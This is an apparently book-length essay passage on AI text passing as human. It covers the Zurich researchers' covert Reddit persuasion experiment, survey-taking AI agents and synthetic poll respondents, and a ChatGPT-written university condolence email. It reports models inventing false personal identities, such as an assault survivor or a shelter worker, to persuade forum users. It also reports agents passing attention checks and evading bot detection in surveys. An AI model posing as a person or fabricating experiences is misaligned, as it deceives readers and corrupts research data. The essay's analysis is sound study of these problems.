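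404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduced several of the comments. In one, a model wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape and described how people had called him a "lucky kid". Another account criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man". A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen "firsthand" the harm done by the "men vs women" narrative.

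### How the experiment worked

The Zurich team described its methods in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The team assigned each new post at random to one of three treatments:

- Generic: the models saw only the post.
- Personalised: the models also received the poster's probable age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
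- Community-aligned: a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reply after further training on comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies. A model then judged them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was harmless. The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

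The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. It measured persuasion by the share of comments that won a delta.

| Source of the comments | Won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Regular commenters with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
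| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

Guessing the poster's age and politics made little difference, since the first two intervals overlap almost completely. The comparison with people is less reliable than the comparison between treatments, because people choose which threads to answer and few of them write 16 drafts and post the best. More than half of the posts also dropped out of the analysis.

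The invented life stories were common. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a model to label 1,532 of the experiment's comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. They found a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a past trauma, in 42.9% of them. The experiment can't show whether these stories won any deltas, because the experimenters never compared comments that had a false identity with comments that didn't.

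### The complaint and its outcome

The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April 2025. The researchers had contacted them only after it ended, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its users. They also filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to block publication, because they thought publishing the study would encourage others to experiment on people without consent. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told the Washington Post that he felt violated by the experiment. He had joined the forum after giving up most other social media, and thought of it as "a safe human place" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

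The researchers replied that users had to be unaware of the persuasion, as they would be if a bad actor were behind it. They admitted breaking the forum's rule and argued that the topic's importance justified it.

The university had formally warned the principal investigator, but at first it defended publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply to the moderators, in which it called the risks "minimal" and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Days later, the university disclosed that its ethics committee had given the team nonbinding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university promised stricter reviews, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

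The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish the study and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The figures in the table come from the draft they shared before that decision.

### Arguments, facts and experiences

A comment can contain an argument readers can assess, a fact they can look up, and a report of something only the writer experienced. A false identity affects each differently.

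The Zurich draft reproduces a thread about paying teachers more in subjects with staff shortages. One user argues that English teachers would resent better-paid physics teachers. Another answers that they shouldn't resent a colleague whose skills are harder to replace. Each can judge the other's argument without knowing who wrote it. If the first comment had come from a model posing as a head teacher, readers would not have a real head teacher's word that such resentment happens, but the quality of the reasoning would be the same.

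Readers should still be careful with such an argument. The tournament selected replies for how convincing they were, so the winner may leave out the best points on the other side, like the hired arguer's sheet about the two boxes. But the same caution would apply if the account had claimed no identity.

One of the accounts defended Costco's chickens partly by saying that the company sells about 100 million of them a year. Readers who look up the sales figures no longer have to rely on the account, but the rest must decide how far to trust the writer, and a false identity can mislead them. For example, a statistic about domestic violence sounds more reliable if it seems to come from someone who works at a shelter.

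Readers can't reliably sense which claims are false. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British political issues in text chats with either an AI or a human persuader. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so few listeners could have checked every claim during the chat.

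The shelter worker's observation, by contrast, can't be looked up. It was worth something only if somebody had worked at a shelter and seen what happened there. If a real worker had asked a model to word the comment, it would still have reported a real observation, but in this case there was no worker and so nobody had observed anything.

The comment written "as a Black man" also depended on its supposed author. It implied that at least one Black man held these views, and it made the writer harder to accuse of racism. The comment was not evidence that any real person held them, though plenty may.

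*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A single comment can do both. The shelter comment made an argument about generalising from groups that readers could inspect, but it also described an invented career that they had no way to check.

### Why it doesn't help that nobody noticed

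The Zurich team reported that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. A Retraction Watch reader asked why AI authorship mattered, since the effect came from the words and everyone on the forum used a pseudonym.

The reader was right about the effect, but the effect may not have been justified. In the bus example, someone who mistakes the model's post for a person's will be 90% sure of the crash when they should be 50% sure. This mistake happens because nobody notices that a model wrote the post. Users who had recognised the shelter worker as a model could have ignored the claimed shelter work and still considered the argument. Pseudonyms don't remove the problem, because readers still assume that the person behind the name exists and remembers what they describe.

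The users' silence is also weak evidence that the accounts were well disguised. The researchers launched 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users. A Reddit spokesperson later told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward.

Once readers know that such accounts exist, they start to doubt honest people too. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants chatted with either a human or an AI adviser, and 53% of those who had talked to a person thought they had been talking to an AI. A real survivor who posts on ChangeMyView about being assaulted may now face the same doubt.

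### People make up stories too

People also invent life stories online, and these are worth no more than the ones models invent. If people lied as often as models do, and could produce as many false stories with as little effort, readers would have no reason to treat human and AI stories differently.

Nobody knows how often the forum's human users lie about themselves, but we can set a rough limit. Jaidka and Ahmed counted identity claims that a writer uses to gain authority. They also cite earlier ChangeMyView research that found most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority. Even if half of the counter-arguments did, about 86% of those claims would have to involve a false identity for people to match the 42.9% in the Zurich comments. Some users certainly lie, but a rate that high is hard to believe.

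Inventing people also takes more work for a person than for an AI. The released comments had a median length of 226 words and ran to roughly 350,000 words in total, as much as several novels. A human liar would have to write all this, keep each character's story straight and perhaps live with some shame. Fake accounts cost little for anyone. Researchers found services that sell throwaway phone numbers for verifying accounts, typically for less than 30 US cents each, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). Such accounts are much more useful to an operator who can also invent a life for each one with little effort.

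The Zurich team ran 13 accounts after Reddit hid the others. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that one adversary could operate thousands of AI personas, each with a lasting identity and memory, and make it look as if many independent people agree. They contrast this with Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which relied on human operators. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. The warning is still mostly a forecast. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components are emerging, but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

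The number of personas matters because it affects how likely a reader is to find a true story. Suppose 100 real shelter workers and 10 human impostors each post one story about their work on a forum. A story picked at random has a 91% chance of being true. If a single operator adds stories from 100 invented workers, the chance falls to 48%, even though no other user has started lying.

### A typical story is not a true one

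A more interesting objection is that models learn from what real people wrote, so the story about the "lucky kid" may closely resemble what many real survivors have described. If a made-up story is typical of real ones, perhaps readers can learn from it anyway.

A typical story, even if invented, can help readers imagine a situation or think of questions to ask, as a good novel can. It might also be useful for training counsellors. If a model accurately reflects what survivors have published, its story can give a rough idea of those accounts to a reader who hasn't read them. But the evidence then comes from the published accounts, and a summary with references would let the reader check it.

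An invented story, however typical, can't show that the events happened to anyone and, like machine-written war stories, it adds no new cases. It can't serve as a counterexample either. If someone claims that no shelter worker has ever seen a certain kind of harm, a truthful account from one worker can refute the claim, but invented accounts can't, however numerous or realistic they are. First-hand reports are often most valuable when they depart from what people expect, and a story modelled on earlier accounts can't reveal what those accounts missed.

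There is also little reason to think that the Zurich stories were typical. Suppose that one shelter worker in 16 holds some unusual view, and that a model reproduces this share perfectly. If it writes 16 independent drafts, the chance that at least one expresses the view is 1 − (15/16)¹⁶, or 64%. If the judge always picks such a draft when there is one, readers will see a shelter worker with this view in 64% of threads instead of 6%. Selecting among drafts can therefore make a rare opinion look like the usual one, even when the model is accurate. The accounts also had to argue against whatever the poster believed, which would also have pushed the models toward inventing convenient witnesses.

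A false story can be more dangerous when it resembles real cases. The "representativeness heuristic" is judging how likely something is by how closely it fits a familiar pattern. Jaidka and Ahmed found arguments that relied on it in 40.5% of the comments. Another Retraction Watch reader wondered whether a model's "single Black parent" would reflect actual single Black parents or a remix of stereotypes about them. Readers who believe those stereotypes can't tell from the story, because either version will seem typical to them.

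### Did the life stories change minds?

Later research gives mixed evidence on whether personal stories persuade. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants discussed their opinions with a model. Of those who changed their minds, 50% found its personal stories persuasive, the highest share for any strategy, compared with 34% for logical appeals.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion directly, across about 16,000 conversations, and found no such advantage. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts. The AI, instructed to provide information, moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable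 claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not they were true.

This is better evidence than people's own ratings, and it suggests that the Zurich accounts may have won most of their deltas with facts and arguments. If so, the invented histories deceived people but did little to persuade them. The opinion changes may not have lasted. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

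Covert persuasion may also be harder outside a debate forum. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, whenever the subject fitted the conversation, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot often had no chance to persuade, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw it mention the policy.

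ChangeMyView doesn't have this limitation, because every post invites strangers to argue. The deception also differed from that in the chatbot study, where people knew they were using an AI but not that it was trying to persuade them. ChangeMyView users knew that commenters were trying to persuade them, but had not been told that some of those commenters were AI models.

Labelling the accounts as AI might not have made their arguments less effective. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one, although 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its effect. People can reasonably ignore an AI label when they can judge the chatbot's arguments for themselves, but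 not in the case of the comment about the shelter, because readers would have known from the label that the writer had never worked there.

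## Survey answers given by a model

Readers could judge the argument in the shelter comment no matter who made it, but most survey answers contain no argument. If you tell a pollster that you approve of the president, the pollster learns only what one member of the public thinks, and uses many such answers to estimate what the whole public thinks. If a program with no opinion and no vote answers "yes", its answer adds one to the count without recording anyone's opinion.

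The source of a survey answer matters even when the question has a right answer. Health researchers may want to find out how many people know how malaria spreads. Aung (2026) points out in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses* that survey research assumes answers reflect the respondent's own knowledge, beliefs and experiences, but respondents can now get accurate answers from a model. A chatbot's answer about malaria may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the respondent knows how the disease spreads.

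Survey results can look realistic without measuring anyone's opinions. In June 2026, the firm Wedgewood Polls began publishing polls of American elections, and several major polling averages included them. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that the firm admitted in October that most of its polls had no real data behind them. Those polls gave no information about voters, whether a person or a model had invented the results.

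### An agent that takes surveys

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program to test whether researchers can still assume that a coherent survey answer comes from a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes the program's two parts. One reads the questions on a survey website and enters the answers. The other is a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests, which chooses the answers. For each survey, the model receives an invented person's age, gender, race, education, income, home state and party, along with a record of its earlier answers. Westwood used the same 500 words of general instructions for every survey.

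Westwood had the agent play 300 invented people in each main test. Researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to catch respondents who aren't reading. The agent failed only 10 of 6,000. Its answers were also consistent. The average rent it reported rose from $591 a month for the poorest invented people to $2,154 for the richest. When playing an 88-year-old with three children, it reported spending no time at children's sports events because the children had grown up. When asked for state capitals, it got 30% right playing people who hadn't finished high school and 95.5% right playing people with postgraduate degrees. The same model produced both scores, so neither measured a person's knowledge.

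Each survey cost about five cents to complete, and a standard survey might pay $1.50, so fraudsters could have a financial motive even if they don't care about the results.

Westwood generated most of the answers without going through the web forms, and did not test whether the agent could go undetected in a commercial panel, a pool of people who regularly take surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining a believable account for months while the panel company looks for suspicious patterns. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies, and another used to advise it. Their objection still seems right, because Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how many agents are doing it. However, even a small number might be enough to matter.

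### How few false answers can change a poll

Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll, with 510 preferring candidate A and 490 preferring candidate B. If someone adds 21 false answers for B, B leads by 511 to 510, although only about 2% of the answers are false. At five cents each, the false answers would cost $1.05, not counting the work of getting 21 fake accounts into the sample.

Westwood made a similar calculation for seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Depending on the poll, it would have taken between 10 and 52 false answers to change the leader, and between 55 and 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

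A lead of 510 to 490 is fragile anyway. If exactly 51% of voters prefer A, about one in four honest polls of 1,000 people will show B ahead by chance. Pollsters can reduce that kind of error by asking more people or averaging several polls, but this doesn't help if the same share of every sample is false. Let *f* be the share of answers that are false, *m* the share of false answers that favour B, and *p* the share of real respondents who favour B. The poll will then put B's support at

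(1 − *f*)*p* + *fm* = *p* + *f*(*m* − *p*)

The error in B's measured support is *f*(*m* − *p*), where *f* is the share of answers that are false, *m* is the share of false answers that favour B, and *p* is B's real support. It doesn't depend on sample size. If B's real support is 49% and 2% of answers are false, all favouring B, the error is about one percentage point, whether the poll has 1,000 respondents or 100,000. If only 55% of the false answers favour B, as might happen when people independently let a chatbot answer for them, the error is about a tenth of a percentage point.

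False answers can also distort an experiment without anyone intending it. Westwood gave the agent a well-known experiment on whether people would support a US military strike on another country. In an earlier study with human participants, 50% supported striking a non-democracy and 41% supported striking a democracy, a gap of 9 points. The agent's figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. It also guessed the hypothesis correctly in at least 84% of trials. If one answer in ten came from such an agent, the measured gap would grow from 9 points to 11.5 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34), and the researchers would have little reason to suspect a problem because they had expected a gap.

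### How often models answer

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how often online research participants use AI, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them to the studies the workers completed between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT appeared to have helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and the rate did not rise over time.

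Even so, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. Both figures can be true because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In 55% of assisted submissions, the model helped with a subjective or personal question, such as one about attitudes or preferences.

The true rate among these workers could be higher, since most of them also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't observe. The rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than other workers do.

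In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked instead for agents that complete whole surveys. They chose five tests that people rarely failed in person but that commercial agents with simple instructions often failed. They then counted how many respondents on seven platforms failed at least one.

| Source of the responses | Failed at least one test |
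|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

These estimates may be too high, because a person who pastes in text can also fail a test. The samples were small, with at most 205 people per platform, and Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person. The high rate on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, affected the results. Its respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than people tested in person did, with averages of 2.33 and 0.86. When responses that failed a test were excluded, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

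One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would use it to earn money. But someone who wanted to change the leader in a close poll might pay about $131 for 21 answers.

An earlier study, which Prolific funded, also found the problem concentrated on Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's software flagged about 16% of responses there and less than 1% of those from 12 other providers. The flagged responses were much worse than those of current chatbots, which suggests they came from older, cruder bots. Westwood objected that outside researchers couldn't examine the software, but Zhang and colleagues' independent results make the overall pattern more believable.

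Human respondents can be as uninformative as a model, for example when they click "yes" to everything for a reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a survey of 11,114 Americans from November 2024. Of the respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% gave at least one of four answers that were almost certainly false. Only 1% of the written answers were probably by AI, though Mercer notes that subtler AI answers may have gone undetected.

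### What panels have done about it

Prolific now offers researchers a check for AI agents, which it says was 100% accurate in its internal tests (Gordon, 2026, *Authenticity checks*). *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of about 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain, used the check and found no likely bots in the American sample and two in the British one.

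People who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem. Prolific's tool for detecting such help covers only open-ended questions, but Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers. Workers also risked little, since researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions were known to forbid AI. Because a few workers account for most of the problem, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's record across studies.

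The Pew Research Center, which published Mercer's study, avoids much of the risk by recruiting its main panel offline through random sampling. Someone who wants to add 21 false answers can't simply open 21 accounts, because Pew chooses whom to invite.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers and companies openly use models in place of respondents. In "silicon sampling", they describe a person to a model, ask how that person would answer, and repeat this for a whole sample. If the model has detailed information about one real individual, they call the result a "digital twin". This deceives nobody as long as they label the results. The answers can be informative because models have learned from published polls and other writing, but they are predictions and not new observations.

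Early tests were encouraging. For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate 11 social and political groups while playing American survey respondents. Its average ratings came close to those in a real survey, although its ratings varied less. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a project that made digital twins of over 1,000 people from interviews and reported 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If they repeat 80% of them two weeks later, a twin that matches 68% scores 85%.

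Recent results are less favourable. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys in a Pew test estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that digital twins have also failed to reproduce the views of the individuals they represent.

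Verasight has published more detailed comparisons, though it sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. In its 2025 test, summarised by FlowingData (2025), the error averaged about 8 points for the main demographic groups and reached 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump. About 3% of people answered "don't know", but the models almost never did. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports later experiments in which a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less familiar questions. Bigger models and more data didn't help. One would expect these results if the simulation mostly reproduces polls that people have already answered.

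Synthetic data has so far come closest to matching real polls in 14 Senate races in November 2026. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that the typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages. That is a respectable result for a method that surveys no voters, but elections are also among the subjects that pollsters and journalists cover most.

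An accurate average can hide large errors. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of an equally large group support a policy. A simulation that estimates 20% and 80% gets the overall figure of 50% right but is 20 points off for each group. Similarly, if half the public rates a politician at 0 and the other half at 100, a model that always answers 50 matches the average but not any person's rating.

Too little variation also makes results look more certain than they are. The sample a study needs grows with the square of the spread in people's answers, so if simulated answers have half the real spread, a researcher who plans from them will recruit a quarter of the people needed. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore accepts simulated respondents for finding faulty questions early on, but not for estimating how common or severe symptoms are. Generating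 more answers doesn't solve this, because a larger simulated sample only gives a more precise estimate of the model's output.

Models can also help without replacing respondents. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* uses simulated answers to prepare a questionnaire that selects the best next question for each person. If the simulation is poor, the questions may be less useful, but the answers still come from people.

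### Checking a simulation against people

Every error figure for these simulations comes from a comparison with people's answers or votes. Morris and colleagues could tell that one estimate was off by 2.1 points and another by 12.8 only because someone had also asked people the same questions. A company that simulates answers to a question nobody has polled can't tell how large an error to expect. Good results on older questions are a reason to trust the new estimate only if the new question is similar enough to the older ones.

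The answers used for the check must also come from people. Suppose 60% of the public supports a policy, and a simulation puts support at 40%. If one in five answers in the supposedly human survey came from the same model, that survey would show 56% support (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40). The simulation would then seem to be 16 points off when it was really 20 points off. In general, if a share *f* of the comparison answers comes from the model,

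apparent error = (1 − *f*) × real error

If the 41% of responses that failed on Mechanical Turk all came from the model used in the simulation, the simulation's measured error would be only 59% of its true error. If every response came from that model, the measured error would be zero.

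## A condolence message written by ChatGPT

A condolence message, like a survey answer, is useful mainly as evidence of what a person thinks or feels. Its readers already know that something terrible has happened and want to know that the sender cares.

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University and injured five others. On 16 February, the Office of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion at Peabody College, part of Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, emailed its students about the shooting. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to write mass shooting email* (2023), a line in smaller type at the end read "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023". Academics normally use "personal communication" to cite a letter from someone or a conversation with them.

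*Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, Perrotta's report in the student newspaper, quotes several angry readers. One graduate saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community. A student found it hard to take the message seriously when the sender hadn't taken the time to put their own thoughts and feelings into words. The next day Nicole Joseph, an associate dean, apologised for "poor judgment" but said the office believed in the email's message of inclusivity. Two associate deans then stepped back from their duties during a university review, according to BestColleges' *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting*.

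### What the email was evidence of

Hardly anyone objected to what the email said. It called for respect, understanding and a willingness to learn from mistakes, and readers could agree or disagree with that no matter who wrote it. But students also took the email as a sign that people in the office had thought about the shooting and were worried about them, and the line about ChatGPT gave them reason to doubt that.

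The text already gave some reason for doubt. It referred to "recent Michigan shootings", although there had been only one, and apart from a single mention of Peabody it could have come from any university. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* notes that the email also didn't direct students to any Vanderbilt support services. A tired or hurried person could have written the same email. A phone number for the counselling service would have been useful to students even if ChatGPT had added it.

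The line about ChatGPT was some evidence that the senders were honest, since someone trying to fake concern would probably not have admitted using a model. It was also some evidence that they had made little effort, though students couldn't tell how much of the email ChatGPT had written, because "paraphrase" could cover one sentence or all of them. The line didn't prove that nobody cared, since the staff may have been upset and unsure what to say.

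Suspicion spread to other messages. One student asked whether the university would also use ChatGPT to write a message after a student's death. The newspaper ran the vice provost's earlier email about the shooting through OpenAI's detector, which rated it unlikely to be AI-written. That was little reassurance, because the detector identified only 26% of AI-written text. The university said it didn't use AI systems to generate messages. Peabody's dean later wrote of being "personally saddened", in a statement quoted by Mahoning Matters, and students had to decide whether to believe it.

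### Accuracy and sincerity

The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished two virtues of truthful people, accuracy and sincerity. Putriningrum explains in *The Importance of Sincerity* that accuracy is the active work of weeding out false beliefs, including those from wishful thinking. Sincerity is more basic, a disposition to say what you think you believe. A careless person can sincerely tell you something false, and a liar may have taken great care to find out the truth.

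The reference to several shootings was inaccurate, and anyone could have corrected it from the news. The students' main complaint was about sincerity, which they couldn't check. A condolence message, like a letter of remorse, is sincere only if the sender has the feeling it expresses. Joseph's apology only partly answered that complaint. Her colleagues may well have believed in inclusivity, but people can believe in inclusivity without feeling anything about a particular shooting.

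Moran, whose assurance view came up in connection with forum posts, has a different account of sincerity. He points out that people often misunderstand their own minds, so even spontaneous words are an unreliable guide to what a speaker believes. He thinks sincere speakers accept responsibility for what they say and don't consciously hold back what they believe. This account works better for factual claims than for condolences, because an office's staff could believe and defend every sentence in a condolence email without any of them being sad.

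### Why it matters that a message took trouble

Since readers can't observe a sender's feelings, they look for something that a person without those feelings would be unlikely to do. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea, called costly signalling, to the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi. A signal is trustworthy only if faking it isn't worthwhile. In Spence's classic example, a degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers would find the course too hard to finish.

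The same reasoning applies to a condolence letter. Suppose anyone who sends one gains *r* from seeming considerate, and a sender who cares also gains *v* from comforting the reader. If writing the letter costs *c*, an indifferent person will write only if *r* > *c*, and a caring person will write if *r* + *v* > *c*. The letter is therefore a sure sign of care only when

*r* < *c* < *r* + *v*

We can measure all three in minutes of work. If *r* is 10 and *v* is 60, only someone who cares will write a letter that takes 45 minutes. If a model reduces the work to two minutes, indifferent people will send one too. A caring person may still spend 45 minutes on a letter, but if it looks the same as a two-minute one, the reader can no longer tell that the sender cared.

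For a college, *r* is large, because people would criticise it for ignoring a mass shooting. Even an indifferent college would probably send something, so such statements were already weak evidence of concern before ChatGPT existed. One Peabody senior similarly thought universities routinely released empty statements, and called the email "more of a mask-off moment" than a revelation.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people care about this because someone's empathy helps them predict how close the relationship will be and whether that person will stand by them later. Empathy is a poorer guide when it takes little effort or is outsourced. On this view, a bereaved person reading a friend's letter is partly trying to judge whether the friend will still support them next month.

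### The same words with different labels

Several experiments have changed only what readers believed about a text's source. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set on empathy, nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and received a reply. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told only some people this and told the others that another participant was writing.

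People who thought a person had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought a person had written it would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study with 272 people and a different model, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.47.

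Rubin and colleagues also found that people gave supposedly human replies lower ratings if they suspected that AI had helped, even though nobody had suggested this to them. Zhao found no clear sign of this effect in the smaller sample. If the effect holds up, a person who writes every word unaided can lose credit just because the reader knows that models exist.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied trust at work in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and summarise the results in the university's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%, according to the university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People who knew AI well also reacted this way.

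Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to read different kinds of text and rate each text's author. They then told the readers that AI had written or edited some percentage of the text, chosen at random, and asked them to rate the author again. GPT-4o had written all the texts. The more AI the readers thought the author had used, the further their ratings fell.

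The type of text mattered too. On a seven-point scale, ratings of how caring the author was fell about half a point more for personal letters than for texts such as encyclopedia entries, but ratings of competence fell less for the letters. One reader questioned whether an apology was sincere even when told that AI's share of it was only 10%.

### Bias or a sound inference?

Readers may have been judging the sender as well as the words, though people often describe these results as a bias against AI because the words didn't change. When Rubin and colleagues' participants rated how empathic a reply was, some may have meant the wording and others the responder. A label should change only a judgement of the responder, because people who believed that another participant had sympathised with them thought better of the responder than people who were told it was an AI could.

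One way to separate the two explanations is to replace the model with a human ghostwriter. The ghostwriter should do about as much harm as the model if readers are inferring how much the sender cared, but little harm if they only dislike machines.

Dorigoni and Giardino (2025), in *The illusion of empathy*, ran this test with 120 people. Participants read a card that Roberta had sent with flowers to her friend Anna in hospital. Anna either had just given birth or was terminally ill. Participants rated the card from 1 to 5. They then learned that Roberta had written it herself, used ChatGPT or asked the florist to write it, and they rated it again.

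| Who wrote the card | Authenticity before | Authenticity after | Respect before | Respect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberta | 3.83 | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.22 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 2.08 | 4.42 | 3.40 |
| The florist | 3.80 | 2.15 | 4.35 | 3.60 |

Attributing the card to the florist reduced its perceived authenticity nearly as much as attributing it to ChatGPT. Most of that drop therefore seems to come from learning that Roberta hadn't written the card, and very little from learning that a machine had. Respect fell somewhat more with ChatGPT, which could reflect some dislike of AI, but with only 40 people per group the difference could be chance.

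Authenticity ratings also rose when people learned that Roberta had written the card, which a simple dislike of AI can't explain. The rise would fit if readers had been unsure who wrote it. If they were initially about 75% confident that the words were Roberta's, their first rating should be a weighted average of the two later ones, 0.75 × 4.35 + 0.25 × 2.1, or about 3.8, which is almost exactly the rating they gave.

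A label identifying the source of a reply should matter most for the qualities that depend on that source. People can judge largely from the reply itself whether the responder understood them, but not whether the responder shared their sadness. In Zhao's study, the label had no statistically significant effect on whether people felt that the responder understood them, but it had a clear effect on whether they felt that the responder shared their feelings or wanted to help.

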